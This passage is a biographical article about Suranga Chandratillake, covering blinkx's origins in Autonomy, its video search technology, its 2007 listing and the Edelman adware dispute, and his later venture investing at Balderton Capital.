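# Suranga Chandratillake: from blinkx founder to Balderton Capital partner

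## How did Chandratillake go from studying computer science to running blinkx?

Suranga Chandratillake is a British computer scientist and investor, born in Kandy, Sri Lanka, in 1977 and raised in Manchester. He studied at Cambridge, worked as an engineer at the Cambridge software company Autonomy, and co-founded blinkx in 2004. The company started with a program for searching a user's own computer, then turned to online video. He was its chief executive when it listed on the London stock market in 2007. Since 2014 he has been a partner at Balderton Capital, a venture capital firm.

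### Manchester, Cambridge and a short first job

When Chandratillake was about eight, his father, a scientist at the University of Manchester, brought home a BBC Micro, a computer common in British schools in the 1980s. Chandratillake asked for a game, and his father said he could have one once he had learned to program the computer. Chandratillake told this story to Michael Kenward for a 2017 profile in Ingenia, the Royal Academy of Engineering's magazine. He said he was fluent in BASIC, a programming language for beginners, within two weeks, and never got the game because he preferred writing his own programs.

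He read computer science at King's College, Cambridge, from 1997 to 2000, specialising in distributed processing, which splits a computing job across many machines. He chose the subject partly because he found it fairly easy, which left time for economics and politics. The student newspaper, Varsity, asked him to sort out its website because he was a computer scientist, and he became its first web editor. Some profiles, such as TVWeek's *Digital Dealmakers* (2006), credit him with a master's degree. This is presumably the Cambridge MA, which the university gives its BA graduates some years later without further study.

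Chandratillake graduated into the dotcom crash, when investors stopped paying inflated prices for internet businesses, and his first job ended after a few months. His early employers included some technology start-ups and the bank Morgan Stanley, where he was a software developer, but it is unclear which of these jobs the crash ended. Autonomy was still hiring, and he joined it in 2001 as lead research and development engineer on its core engine.

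### What Autonomy's software did

Mike Lynch and Richard Gaunt had founded Autonomy in 1996. It sold software to large organisations with more emails, reports and recordings than anyone could sort by hand. The industry calls this material unstructured data because it does not fit the rows and columns of a database.

Ordinary search programs of the time looked for documents containing the word the user typed, while Autonomy's engine estimated what a document was about. Tech Monitor gave the example of a search for "penguin", which might bring up the bird, the publishing house or the Batman character. Autonomy's software would also look for words such as "feather" and "bird".

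The method is Bayesian inference, which starts with a guess and revises it with each piece of evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a document mentioning penguins is as likely to be about the bird as the publisher. If "feather" occurs in 20% of documents about birds and 1% of documents about publishing, finding it moves the odds to 20 to 1 in favour of the bird. A second word that is twice as common in documents about birds moves the odds to 40 to 1, if the two words are independent evidence. Many weak clues together can outweigh one strong one. In a technical paper, Autonomy (2008) described the result as a percentage probability that a text, phone call or video dealt with a given subject. The engine could also match one whole document against another without anyone having to think of a keyword.

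Autonomy soon sent Chandratillake to California to open an office in Silicon Valley. He was its US chief technology officer, the title he used in an email printed in Search Engine Watch's *The blinkx / Autonomy Relationship* (2005). Kenward's career timeline omits "US" from the title and dates the job from 2003 to 2005, but he had probably left before 2005, since the Guardian journalist Victor Keegan described him as a former Autonomy employee in *All eyes on Blinkx* in July 2004. While in the job, he led the work of making Autonomy's software run in highly distributed environments, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering, which also names Lynch as his mentor.

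### From a desktop project to a company

Chandratillake's time in California got him interested in consumer technology. Partly to cope with the flood of email he received, he set up a small team inside Autonomy to write software that would index and find information on a person's own computer.

Before he arrived, Autonomy had tried the same principle as blinkx in a free program called Kenjin. Gilbane's *Autonomy unveils Kenjin* (2000), published before the program's release, described how it analysed the text on a user's screen and recommended related links from the web and the user's files.

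Chandratillake founded blinkx with Kathy Rittweger, an early employee of the web personalisation company Firefly. Rittweger told Keegan that, while working on a project about Japanese tourism, she had tried to put a whole page into a search engine and found that it would take only ten words. ClickZ's *Blinkx Plans Ad Model for Desktop/Web Search Tool* reported at the time that she later met Chandratillake and that the two developed technology he had worked on at Autonomy. Later biographies, including Balderton's *Suranga Chandratillake*, generally call him the founder and leave her out. The 2004 press coverage is more reliable on this point because reporters interviewed both of them as co-founders. Chandratillake called himself "one of the team that founded blinkx" in his *Turing Lecture 2013*, which he gave around Britain for two professional societies in computing and engineering.

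The program indexed the documents and emails on the user's hard drive. It then read whatever the user had open, picked out the main ideas, and compared the pattern of words with that index and with an index of the web. *Search Startup Moves Beyond Keywords* (Hicks, 2004) put the web index at about 65 million pages. A small toolbar had six icons for the different types of results: web pages, news, blogs, video and audio, the user's own files, and products. The program typically showed three or four results, and sometimes none, because the designers preferred too few to too many.

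Chandratillake wrote in a 2005 email that the core pattern-matching came from Autonomy under licence. His own staff, he said, had built the local indexing and the part that found the main text on a screen, so that the program ignored advertisements and page headers.

Blinkx launched in July 2004 with about ten employees, before Google released its desktop search in October. By March 2005, blinkx's program had a million active users, according to MIT Technology Review's *Search for Couch Potatoes* (2005).

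Chandratillake told Kenward that Autonomy did not keep blinkx because its product and customers were completely different from Autonomy's. Autonomy sold software to corporations, while blinkx gave a program away to individuals and hoped to earn money from advertising. In November 2004, Autonomy launched its own desktop search for company computers, which The Register's *Autonomy offers desktop search* (2004) covered, so the two businesses divided the market by customer.

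### Founded when, and with whose money?

There is strong evidence that blinkx was founded in 2004. People were downloading the program that summer, and Blinkx (2007) gave 2004 as its founding year in a formal notice to the stock exchange. The date 2005 comes from later profiles. Kenward writes that Autonomy set up the standalone business that year, with Chandratillake as chief executive, and the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Suranga Chandratillake OBE FREng* dates the software itself to 2005, which cannot be right. The confusion may come from mixing up the company's founding with a later event. The World Economic Forum's *Suranga Chandratillake*, for example, puts the founding in 2004 and a launch in 2005. Palmer, in *Tech whizz who knew online video was more than a fad*, instead describes blinkx as a division of Autonomy from 2005 that became independent in 2007.

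That last version does not fit what Chandratillake told Search Engine Watch in 2005. He said Autonomy was not a shareholder, but licensed technology to blinkx and held an option to invest under certain circumstances. MediaPost's *Video Search Engine Blinkx Going Public With Autonomy* described the same arrangement in April 2007, shortly before the listing. So blinkx came out of Autonomy and depended on its technology, but Autonomy owned no shares in blinkx for those three years.

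Most accounts of blinkx's funding can be reconciled. Wade Roush wrote in Xconomy's *With a Lifeline to London, Blinkx Builds the World's Largest Video Search* that the company had never raised venture money, because its roots in Autonomy had spared it the usual development costs. The Startups Team, in *Suranga Chandratillake*, reported that it had raised £5 million. MIT Technology Review reported that it had raised $10 million, a little over £5 million in early 2005, from private individuals. Since that money did not come from a venture capital fund, the first two statements can both be true. Palmer also reports an original investment by Autonomy in the "millions of dollars", which is harder to reconcile with the other accounts unless it means money spent while the project was still in-house.

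### The reluctant chief executive

Chandratillake did not run blinkx at first. Rittweger was managing director at the launch and the company's public face. ClickZ's *Execs & Accounts for November 24, 2004* reported that she resigned that November for personal reasons. Mark Opzoomer, a former managing director of Yahoo Europe, became chief executive and still held the post in March 2005, when Chandratillake was chief technology officer.

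The lecture does not mention Opzoomer. In Chandratillake's telling, Autonomy's managers, and Lynch in particular, asked him to be chief executive, and he argued that a computer science degree and some time as a researcher had not equipped him for the job. The published lecture says in one passage that he kept refusing for "about half a year" and in another for "almost a year", and no other account resolves the discrepancy. He agreed on the condition that Autonomy's specialists in finance, marketing, sales and personnel would be available to advise him. He later called this kind of doubt the boffin fallacy, the belief that technologists do not understand business and cannot run companies.

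The date he took over is also uncertain. Search Engine Watch called him chief executive in October 2005, which agrees with Kenward's timeline and with Chandratillake's own count of seven years in the job. But *Blinkx to lead in video search engine* (2006) called him founder and chief technology officer, as did TVWeek that December. He was certainly chief executive by May 2007, when a company notice gave him that title, and 2005 is the most likely start. Balderton's figure of eight years, counted from 2004, leaves no time for Opzoomer's tenure.

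### What a user cost

Marketing was one of the first parts of the job he felt unprepared for. In his lecture, he gives the example of blinkx Pico, a free program for Mac or PC that the company promoted before it focused on video. When a user opened a web page, Pico identified it and fetched related news, web pages, encyclopaedia articles and advertisements.

Pico showed about four advertisements a day. The company calculated that an average user would bring in $2.20 before dropping the program, based on how long people kept it, how many advertisements they clicked and what a click was worth. Autonomy's marketing staff advised Chandratillake to treat that figure as the selling price. He could lose money on some users during a launch, but the average cost of finding a user had to stay below $2.20.

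The company tried three ways of finding them. The costs per user are Chandratillake's own figures, and the last column subtracts each from $2.20.

| Method | What the company paid for | Visitors who installed Pico | Cost per user | Gain or loss per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press coverage | Agencies and press tours | No figure published | $5.60 | −$3.40 |
| Banner advertisements | Under 1 cent per showing | 10% | $5.00 | −$2.80 |
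| Search advertisements | 45 cents per click | About half | $0.81 | +$1.39 |

His published inputs do not quite produce the last two costs. For search advertising the gap is small. At 45 cents a click, with half the visitors installing the program, each user would cost 90 cents, while an installation rate of 56% would give 81 cents. The gap is larger for banner advertising. He put the cost of bringing someone to the site at around $2, which comes to $20 a user if one visitor in ten installed the program. Perhaps the $2 was an early estimate that already assumed a better installation rate, but this is a guess. Search advertising is the cheapest of the three methods on either calculation.

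Chandratillake attributed the differences to how much people knew when they reached the site. Those who had read an article about Pico had a good idea of what it did. A banner got a few seconds of attention, and many who clicked on it decided they did not want the product. People who clicked on a search advertisement had already been looking for that kind of product.

Because the limit applied to the average, the company did not have to drop the expensive methods. By his figures, a mix of press and search users would break even if about 29% came through the press. He came to see marketing as a modelling problem with many variables, which involved making small changes, recording the results and moving money to whatever worked. This was closer to computer science than he had expected.

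The calculation missed one benefit of press coverage, the worst of the three methods by cost. Besides producing almost 100 articles, the coverage brought blinkx to the attention of people in the industry. This was timely because Microsoft, Apple and Google were overtaking blinkx in desktop search, where they could build on their own operating systems and web indexes. Blinkx already had some video search, with an icon for it on the July 2004 toolbar. Chandratillake told Palmer that he saw the potential of video that Thanksgiving, when he looked online for help carving a turkey and found a small, grainy clip easier to follow than any of the written instructions. In the lecture, he credited an expert at the search company Ask Jeeves, whom blinkx had met through the press campaign. The expert had used blinkx's software and told the company that it should do video search because Ask Jeeves needed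 help with it.

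## How did blinkx's video search work, and what became of the company?

Between 2004 and 2006, hundreds of companies began putting video online, and their clips were spread across thousands of sites with no common catalogue. Web pages had once been just as hard to find. Google addressed this by counting links. If 100 pages link to one page about dogs and only one links to each of the others, the first is probably the important one. But a search engine first has to identify the pages about dogs from their text, and a video has no text to search.

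### Indexing the sound and pictures

The first video search engines relied on descriptions written by people. This suited broadcast programmes, which already had listings like those in the Radio Times, but worked badly for amateur clips. The next engines used the title, description, tags and upload date, and took the number of views as a sign of relevance. Chandratillake argued in his lecture that both approaches failed because they relied on text about the video and ignored the video itself.

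Blinkx's method, which Chandratillake called deep-indexing, began with speech recognition based on a hidden Markov model. The model treats speech as a sequence of sounds that the computer cannot observe directly and must infer from the audio signal. It contains the probability that each sound produces a given signal and the probability that one sound follows another. The software looks for the sequence of sounds that best fits both sets of probabilities.

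The same reasoning works with whole words. In an invented example, the sound after "polar" has a probability of 0.6 if the speaker said "pear" and 0.4 if the speaker said "bear". If "bear" follows "polar" 30% of the time and "pear" follows it 0.1% of the time, "bear" scores 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and "pear" scores 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006. The software chooses "bear" because its score is 200 times higher, although the sound alone favoured "pear".

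Chandratillake said the system could transcribe about 30 languages very accurately, whatever the accent or jargon, but he gave no error rate. Other software went through the pictures frame by frame. It divided long videos into scenes, much like paragraphs, read on-screen text and recognised the faces of well-known people. Xconomy adds that blinkx collected closed captions where a video had them. A search for an election could therefore find a clip titled "Tuesday" if a newsreader in the clip talked about that election.

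Much of this technology came from Autonomy. Blinkx's *Placing of Shares* (2009) described the search engine as backed by 110 patents and 12 years of research costing $150 million. That research would have begun in 1997, well before blinkx existed, so it must include Autonomy's work.

### How blinkx earned money

Blinkx also ran the index in reverse. A search starts with a user's words and finds matching videos, while an advertising system starts with a video and finds the most relevant advertisement. Blinkx launched a service of this kind, AdHoc, in June 2007. By 2010, according to Xconomy, the company had four main sources of revenue:

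- Blinkx took a share of the advertising revenue when a search led to a video belonging to one of its 720 content partners.
- AdHoc placed advertisements before a video or over part of the picture.
- Companies paid for sponsored places in the search results, mostly to get their own video advertisements seen.
- Other websites paid to use blinkx's search once they passed a few thousand searches a day. Newspapers were the most common customers, and the idea of showing videos beside articles had come from them.

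### The 2007 demerger and listing

Blinkx needed about $50 million to break even. Chandratillake spoke to venture capital and private equity investors, but some offered valuations he thought made no sense and others had their own plans for the technology. Citi, the bank advising blinkx, suggested AIM. He told Xconomy that this had seemed "a really bizarre idea" for a company based in California, but he came to like it. AIM's rules were much lighter than those for listed companies in the United States. London also had institutions that, unlike venture capitalists, would buy shares without wanting to help run the business.

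The bank's analysts valued blinkx by discounted cash flow. They forecast its profits for the next five years and reduced the later ones, because money in the future is worth less than money now. At a discount rate of 10% a year, for example, a $10 million profit five years away counts as $6.2 million. The analysts valued blinkx at about $250 million, so it had to sell a fifth of the company to raise $50 million.

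Autonomy had to own blinkx before it could hand the business to its shareholders, so it presumably used its earlier option to invest. Autonomy's *Completion of Demerger* (2007) describes how it transferred 90% of the existing business, Blinkx UK Limited, to a new company, Blinkx plc. In return, Blinkx plc gave Autonomy's shareholders one blinkx share for each Autonomy share they held on the evening of 21 May. Autonomy then exchanged its remaining 10% for shares in Blinkx plc. Trading began on 22 May, so Xconomy's date of July 2007 is wrong.

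The stock exchange notices give these numbers:

| Blinkx shares | Number | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Began trading on 22 May, after the demerger | 197,232,443 | 71.1% |
| Issued to Autonomy | 21,931,383 | 7.9% |
| Sold to new investors at 45p | 56,444,444 | 20.3% |
| Unexplained difference | 1,862,365 | 0.7% |
| Total | 277,470,635 | 100% |

The sale raised £25.4 million (56,444,444 shares at 45p) and valued the whole company at £124.9 million (277,470,635 shares at 45p). Autonomy's 21.9 million shares were 10% of the company before the sale to new investors and 7.9% afterwards, yet Blinkx's *Placing Price* (2007) lists Autonomy at 10.0% after the sale. Either Autonomy held other shares or the notice gives the pre-sale figure. The notice also lists Mike Lynch, who became a non-executive director of blinkx, at 8.7%.

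Chandratillake said investors asked for three times as many shares as were on offer. The shares closed their first day at 65p, which valued blinkx at £180 million. Crowell's *Blinkx IPO shares soar to near-record debut* gives the first-day rise as 40%, but it was 44%.

### Losses, then a value above $1 billion

In its first financial period, which ended in March 2008, blinkx lost $16.1 million on revenue of $6.5 million. One-off costs of the demerger and listing made up $11.5 million of the loss, but sales and marketing cost $7.3 million, more than revenue. In the same results, Blinkx (2008) announced that its index had more than tripled since the listing, from 7 million hours of video to 26 million. However, at the listing it had claimed over 13 million hours, which would mean the index had only doubled.

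Carnelley (2009) reported in *Blinkx share issue as revenues grow but losses mount* that revenue for the six months to September 2009 doubled to $13 million, while the operating loss widened from $4.3 million to $7.4 million. That November, blinkx raised £5 million by selling another 27.9 million shares at 18p, 60% below the listing price. Autonomy promised to buy any shares that other investors did not want, and took some of them. Blinkx described itself as fully funded and said the money would let it seize opportunities in a recovery. Carnelley's explanation is more convincing: blinkx was using up its cash, $8 million of it in six months.

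Blinkx was profitable by late 2010, roughly on the schedule Chandratillake had set at the listing, and sold another $31 million of shares that October. The share price peaked at 218p on 6 January 2014, according to ShareSoc's *Blinkx* (2014), a post on a blog for individual shareholders. With about 400 million shares in issue, the company was then worth roughly £870 million, well over $1 billion. Chandratillake had left the chief executive role 18 months earlier.

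### Two purchases and a new chief executive

Blinkx made two purchases under Chandratillake that later caused it trouble. In April 2009 it bought assets of Zango, a failed American adware company. Zango had agreed in 2006 to pay $3 million to settle a case over deceptive installations brought by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. In November 2011 blinkx bought Prime Visibility Media Group, the parent of AdOn, which supplied websites and advertisers with visitors from other sources. Blinkx also bought Burst Media, a network of publishers' websites, that year.

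How much of Zango blinkx bought is in dispute. A blinkx spokeswoman said it bought about 10% of the assets, while Zango's former chief technology officer, Ken Smith, insisted it bought 100%. Ben Edelman, an associate professor at Harvard Business School who had studied Zango's software since 2004, collected both statements. In *The Darker Side of Blinkx*, he also objected to the company's 2010 financial report, which said the assets were bought from "a consortium of financial institutions" and did not name Zango. Blinkx said in the report that it could not practicably separate the results of these assets from the rest of its business, but Edelman saw no good reason why it couldn't.

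Brian Mukherjee, the head of Prime Visibility, joined blinkx with the purchase and became its chief operating officer. On 19 July 2012 he replaced Chandratillake as chief executive. Chandratillake became president and chief strategy officer and remained an executive director. In Blinkx's *Directorate Change* (2012), the chairman said Chandratillake had recommended the change himself, and Chandratillake said the company needed a broader set of management skills.

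He gave a more personal reason in Xconomy's *Blinkx Reinvents Itself Again, Adapting to the Future of Video* (2012). Much of the job had become refining and growing what already existed, which he found harder to get excited about. He had thought he would have to leave altogether, but the board urged him to be sure that was what he wanted. He stayed to work on products, starting with a redesign of blinkx.com for people who wanted to browse instead of search.

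### What Edelman tested

Edelman published his post on 28 January 2014, eight days after an unrelated notice that Chandratillake was joining Balderton. He alleged that blinkx still ran Zango's adware, that AdOn still sold worthless traffic and that blinkx charged for advertisements nobody could see.

For the first allegation, he searched Google for the Chrome browser, clicked on an advertisement and reached a site that packaged Chrome with other software. The installer offered him five extra programs, including Weather Alerts. The page for Weather Alerts did not mention advertising, and during the whole installation he was asked to accept at least 14 documents totaling 37,564 words. He traced Weather Alerts to blinkx through the design of its pop-ups, references to old Zango products in its code and the distinctive way it requested advertisements.

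He then tested the adware. While he was browsing Walmart's website, it opened a pop-up that led back to Walmart through an affiliate link, which earns its owner a commission on any sale. Walmart would have paid that commission for a customer who was already on its site. The money would have gone to a third party that paid blinkx to show the pop-up. Edelman accused blinkx of doing nothing to stop the practice.

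In discussing AdOn, he drew on his work for advertising clients. He had reported more than 20 cases of tainted traffic to them in 2013. In one case the visits came from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and in another from invisible frames inside web pages.

The hidden advertisements were on blinkx.com. When Edelman clicked on an episode of the American news programme *60 Minutes*, the site opened a new tab with a home video of a dog. A video advertisement started in the original tab, where he could not see it, and he said blinkx still billed the advertiser. He also cited an analysis in which the advertising company Vindico found only 23% of blinkx's video advertisements viewable, by a standard that required only half the picture to be on screen for one second.

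Finally, he estimated that blinkx earned about $927,000 per employee, compared with $434,000 to $532,000 at four competitors. He suspected that adware and similar practices explained the gap. This indirect evidence is weaker than his tests because companies with different businesses can need very different numbers of staff.

Edelman had prepared part of the research for a paying client. He did not identify the client at first, but in early February he disclosed that it was two US investment firms he was not free to name. He said he did not trade in companies he wrote about and that the firms had not required him to publish. He also said they had told him they did not change their position on blinkx after reading the post. In the disclosure, he did not say what that position was. A client who had bet on a fall in the share price would have gained from the post, which is a reason to check his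 tests carefully but does not make them wrong.

### The fall in the shares and blinkx's reply

The shares fell about 31% on 30 January. City A.M.'s *Blinkx shares plunge 30pc on academic blog* gives the closing price as 122.4p, and other reports put the day's fall at up to 33%. That afternoon, Blinkx issued its *Statement re Share price movement* (2014), which rejected Edelman's assertions and conclusions without discussing them and said that trading was in line with expectations. Edelman wanted a fuller denial. He challenged the company to state that it had no adware under any name, directly or through a subsidiary, according to City A.M.'s *Professor calls for full denial over Blinkx note*.

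Edelman soon had to correct his post, which had described Local Weather, the company behind Weather Alerts, as part of blinkx. Darby (2014), citing a Daily Telegraph article, reported that he removed the claim after Local Weather's independent owner came forward to defend blinkx. The correction left most of his allegation about the adware in place. The amended post still maintained that blinkx powered the program and supplied all its advertising, and blinkx later acknowledged a commercial relationship in which it provided the "monetization engine" for Weather Alerts and similar programs.

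Blinkx published a detailed rebuttal at the end of March. In *Blinkx hits back at professor’s damning blog*, Mukherjee told Smith that the company had spent five days on an internal review and then opened its findings to the risk consultancy Kroll and the law firm DLA Piper. According to Advanced Television's *blinkx defends advertising figures* (2014), blinkx said the review had found "numerous factual errors" in the post. Mukherjee added that many of the allegations concerned events from ten years earlier. That could apply to Zango's early history, but Edelman had run the Walmart test nine days before he published.

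The company's main defence was that other firms had distributed the software. It said that the site offering Chrome was neither part of blinkx nor an affiliate, and that blinkx's own terms prohibited what Edelman had seen at Walmart. Edelman replied in April, in *Blinkx Adware Revisited*, that the FTC had held Zango responsible for the conduct of its distributors and of their distributors. He also criticised the review. A consultant to blinkx had described interviewing its staff and managers, who might not know how distributors behaved, and Edelman thought test installations would have been more informative.

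His follow-up contained new tests, and he said that nobody had paid for it. Offers of the game Flappy Bird and a Snapchat program for Windows instead delivered adware that he traced to blinkx. In another test, he searched for "cheap flights" over an encrypted connection to Google, and the adware sent those words unencrypted to a travel website, in a link still labeled "Zango". He and a colleague, Wesley Brandi, also listed ten more cases like the one at Walmart, all from a single 12-hour run of their automated tests.

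No regulator is known to have made a finding against blinkx. A lawyer for the company asked the FTC whether its order against Zango also bound blinkx. By the lawyer's account, an official replied informally that the order might no longer be enforceable after Zango's bankruptcy, but the agency's staff declined to give a binding view of blinkx's practices. Blinkx also asked the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to investigate short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, but no result of that request is known.

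Edelman's allegations were against the company and he did not accuse Chandratillake of anything. The executive he named in the January post was Mukherjee. But Chandratillake was chief executive when blinkx bought the Zango assets and AdOn's parent, and when it published the 2010 report that left out Zango's name. The tests date from after the handover, when he was still an executive director and chief strategy officer. Mukherjee spoke for blinkx in the dispute, and there is no known public reply from Chandratillake.

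### RhythmOne and Taptica

Later in 2014, blinkx warned that its profits would fall short and blamed Edelman's post. Interactive Investor's *Blinkx blames profit warning on "disparaging blog"* put the company's value at £139 million, down from £747 million just before the post. The post may not explain the whole fall, because advertisers were also moving to mobile phones and to automated auctions for advertising space. Blinkx restructured itself around both.

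Blinkx changed its name to RhythmOne in June 2016 (Blinkx, *Change of Name and TIDM*, 2016). By then video search was a small part of its identity. When Mukherjee stepped down in 2017, he said the company had changed during his five years from "a niche video search engine" to an advertising technology platform.

Chandratillake stayed on the board until February 2018. RhythmOne (2018) announced on 2 February that he would resign once it completed its purchase of YuMe, a video advertising company, which it expected to do later that day. It also said he had been a non-executive director since 2012, but the company had called him an executive director in notices from 2012 and January 2014. Those notices are better evidence because they date from the time, so he must have become non-executive after January 2014.

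RhythmOne lasted another 14 months as a separate company. Taptica, another advertising technology business on AIM, made an offer for all its shares, and the merger took effect on 1 April 2019. *Changes to state post-offer intentions with regard to RhythmOne* (2019), which Taptica issued that July under its new name, Tremor International, confirmed the merger date.

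## What does he do as an investor at Balderton Capital?

Chandratillake joined Balderton Capital in January 2014 as a general partner, one of the people who own the firm and decide what it invests in. Balderton, which grew out of the Silicon Valley investor Benchmark Capital, backed young European companies. According to FinSMEs (2014), he was to focus on early-stage investments in online media and technology. He moved from California to London for the job and remained blinkx's chief strategy officer. A 2018 NOAH Conference brochure dates his start to 2013, but the news reports from January 2014 are better evidence.

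He told Kenward, in Ingenia, that he and his wife already had a tentative plan to return to Europe, and that a company's success felt more important there than in Silicon Valley, where another company would be along five minutes later. In City A.M.'s *Blinkx founder joins Balderton Capital to lead startup funding*, he said that Europe had gone from a hard place for entrepreneurs to one with many interesting young companies. He had enjoyed investing his own money in start-ups and wanted to help new chief executives with problems he had already faced.

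### How a venture fund makes its money

Balderton raises money from institutions for funds with a fixed life and uses it to buy minority stakes in private technology companies. It may hold a stake for seven to ten years. In London South East's *Investing Matters Podcast, Episode 38, Suranga Chandratillake, General Partner at Balderton Capital*, recorded in 2023, Chandratillake said he expected 25% to 30% of investments to end up worth nothing. He expected most of the others to do reasonably well, and the fund's returns to depend on one or two that did extremely well.

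In a made-up example, a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies, or $100 million in all. Six fail, and twelve return one and a half times the investment, for a total of $90 million, which is $10 million less than the fund invested. If the last two companies each return 20 times the investment, they add $200 million and the fund ends with $290 million. If the fund had sold those two early, at five times the investment, it would have only $140 million. This is why Chandratillake said he would rather hold a successful company until it was worth $10 billion or more than sell it at $1 billion.

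### From 4,000 proposals to a deal

In 2017, Chandratillake estimated that Balderton saw about 4,000 ideas a year. Some founders approached the firm directly, its staff spotted other companies, and a few tips came from angels, who invest their own money in very young companies. Each of the five partners might examine up to 200 ideas, so at most a quarter got a closer look. Balderton had made just over 200 investments in its first 21 years, or about ten a year. At that rate, it invested in roughly one idea in 400. Once Chandratillake liked a company and had persuaded it to take his money, a deal could take as little as two weeks.

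The firm then concentrated on Series A, typically investing $5–6 million in a team of 30 to 40 people. Two smaller rounds usually come first. A pre-seed round gives a few people with an idea perhaps $50,000 to $200,000, and a seed round follows once they have a first version of the product. By Series A, a year or two after that, the company has users or paying customers. In 2023, Chandratillake said a Series A was usually $4–15 million.

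Balderton has since also started investing in later rounds. Two new partners built a growth investing team, which invests from about Series C onward, and in 2021 the firm raised two funds, including one of $600 million for early-stage companies. In 2017 its funds held $2.3 billion. By 2026, Balderton had raised $5.7 billion, backed more than 300 companies, and was investing at every stage from seed to stock-market listing.

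Balderton's partners have equal votes on investments and share the profits equally, regardless of which partner brought in the deal. Chandratillake argues that this helps founders, because every partner has the same reason to answer their calls. The arrangement also makes it harder to credit any one partner with a success.

### What he looks for

Balderton has studied which of its past investments worked. According to Chandratillake, the successful companies nearly always stayed in the same market and kept at least one founder, while their products often changed a lot. He therefore gives less weight to a company's current product and revenue. He asks whether its market is very large and likely to change within ten years, and whether the founders would notice if their plan was failing and find a better one.

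He gave no figures for this study. Investors are more likely to replace the founders of a struggling company, so keeping a founder could be a result of success as well as a cause.

He also counts a business as a technology company only if it does something its customers could not have had without the technology. He told Kenward that he saw nothing wrong with online wine shops, where a customer orders a bottle from a website and receives it from a warehouse, but that the computer was incidental to the business. Vivino, which Balderton did back, lets people photograph a wine label or a restaurant's wine list with their phones. Its software recognises the wines, shows what other drinkers thought of them and finds someone who sells them. Chandratillake said that doing all this on a phone had been impossible five years earlier.

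Some of the companies he has backed don't easily pass this test. Smol, whose board he joined, delivers laundry detergent to homes, and Beauty Pie is a buyers' club for cosmetics.

### His investments and the firm's

Balderton's profile of him, *Suranga Chandratillake*, is the best guide to his own work. In January 2025 it listed eight companies where he sat on the board and 13 "related investments". Balderton had first backed four of these 21 companies, including Vivino and Contentful, before he arrived. The table shows eight of the 21, with later news from the firm's announcements.

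| Company | What it does | Balderton first invested | His role | Outcome or latest news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contentful | Manages content for websites and apps | 2012 | Board member | Salesforce agreed to buy it in 2026 |
| Vivino | Recognises wine labels and sells wine | 2013 | Board member from 2014, but no longer by 2025 | Raised $155 million in its Series D |
| Magic Pony Technology | Machine learning for images and video | 2015 | Board member | Twitter bought it in 2016 |
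| Healx | Looks for treatments for rare diseases | 2018 | Board member | Raised $47 million in 2024 |
| Tessian | Machine learning to prevent data loss by email | 2018 | Investor | Proofpoint bought it in 2023 |
| Wayve | Self-driving software | 2019 | Board member | Raised $1.5 billion in 2026 |
| GitGuardian | Finds passwords and keys exposed in code | 2019 | Board member | Raised $50 million in 2026 |
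| Hubilo | Runs online and hybrid events | 2021 | Investor | Balderton exited in 2024 |

Contentful, based in Berlin, makes a "headless" content management system. Older systems tie an article or product description to the layout of one website, while Contentful stores it separately and sends it to any site or app. Another Balderton partner, Roberto Bonanzinga, co-led the first investment, which valued the company at €2 million. Balderton's *Salesforce enters agreement to acquire Contentful* is a first-person account by the partner who took over the board seat when Bonanzinga left, presumably Chandratillake. He met the founders in December 2014, when Contentful had yearly revenue of about $200,000. Bonanzinga deserves credit for finding the company, and Chandratillake for working with it for more than a decade.

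Investors valued Contentful at over $3 billion in 2021. Tech.eu's *Berlin-founded Contentful snapped up by Salesforce* (2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the sale price, so Balderton's profit is unknown.

Wayve is the largest success, at least on paper, among the companies on his list that Balderton first backed after he joined. It came out of Cambridge and develops AI that learns to drive a car. Balderton invested in its Series A in 2019, a round of $20 million according to the investor database NFX's *Investing Profile*. Wayve raised more than $1 billion in 2024 from investors including SoftBank, Nvidia and Microsoft, and its 2026 round valued it at $8.6 billion. Balderton won't know its return until it sells its shares. In *Brunch with Balderton’s Suranga* (Lewin, 2023), Chandratillake says that it can take ten years to find out whether an investment was right, and that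 a company can do well for seven of them and then go wrong.

Magic Pony was a much quicker exit, with Twitter buying it in June 2016, the year after Balderton invested. Kenward's 2017 timeline still lists Chandratillake on the company's board, which is probably an oversight.

Kenward also mentions Sketchfab, a website for sharing 3D designs, and 3D Hubs, which connected customers with local 3D printers. Chandratillake talked about both in the interview, but they look like the firm's investments rather than his. Neither is on his list. Balderton first invested in Sketchfab in 2013, before he joined, and Epic Games later bought it. Another partner, James Wise, wrote the firm's account of 3D Hubs when the manufacturer Protolabs bought that company. The same goes for the digital bank Revolut, Balderton's best-known success, and the database company MySQL, which Chandratillake has described as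 an early investment by the firm.

His failures are harder to find. At the rate he gave in 2023, five or six of the 21 companies would end up worth nothing, but the profile doesn't list any as failures. It lists seven as sold or exited, without prices. Some of these may have lost money, possibly including Hubilo, which grew quickly when the pandemic moved events online and raised about $150 million in 2021. Balderton had exited by 2024. The profile is on the firm's own website, which is a poor source of bad news, and many of his investments are too recent to judge.

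His newer investments include Grand Games, which makes mobile games, and Lindus Health, which runs clinical trials. NFX credits him with both, in January 2025 rounds of $30 million and $55 million respectively. Grand Games raised another $70 million a little over a year later, at about six times its earlier valuation. His current Balderton profile also links to the March 2026 announcement of an $18 million round for Escape, whose AI agents test companies' software for security weaknesses, which suggests but does not prove that he was involved.

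### Where European companies run short of money

In 2017, Chandratillake thought Britain had plenty of angel investors but too few investors for the next step, so a start-up could find its first money and then struggle to raise millions. In Cambridge, angels had trouble getting venture capitalists interested in the companies they had backed. Silicon Valley had people who would invest as little as $5,000, and they were very good at passing companies on to larger investors.

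By 2023, he was more worried about later-stage funding. A company worth $350–500 million might need another $50–100 million to become worth billions, and few European funds could invest that much. If American or Asian investors weren't interested, he could see why a founder would sell.

Balderton had started its own growth investing by then, so he had a commercial interest in this argument. But the funding of the companies he works with mostly supports it. American investors led Contentful's 2021 round and GitGuardian's in 2026, and the three investors Balderton named in Wayve's 2024 round were Japanese and American. Vivino is an exception, since the Swedish firm Kinnevik led its $155 million round. So European companies can raise large sums, but often from outside Europe. Chandratillake worries that their management may move to where the investors are, and that much of the companies' value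 may go with it.

He also wanted more companies to come out of Cambridge, where he lives. He told Lewin that he had backed only three there, partly because the city is strongest in biotechnology, in which Balderton invests little. He thought too many Cambridge founders were still science professors or postgraduates, while at Stanford even historians started companies.

### Why he likes companies to go public

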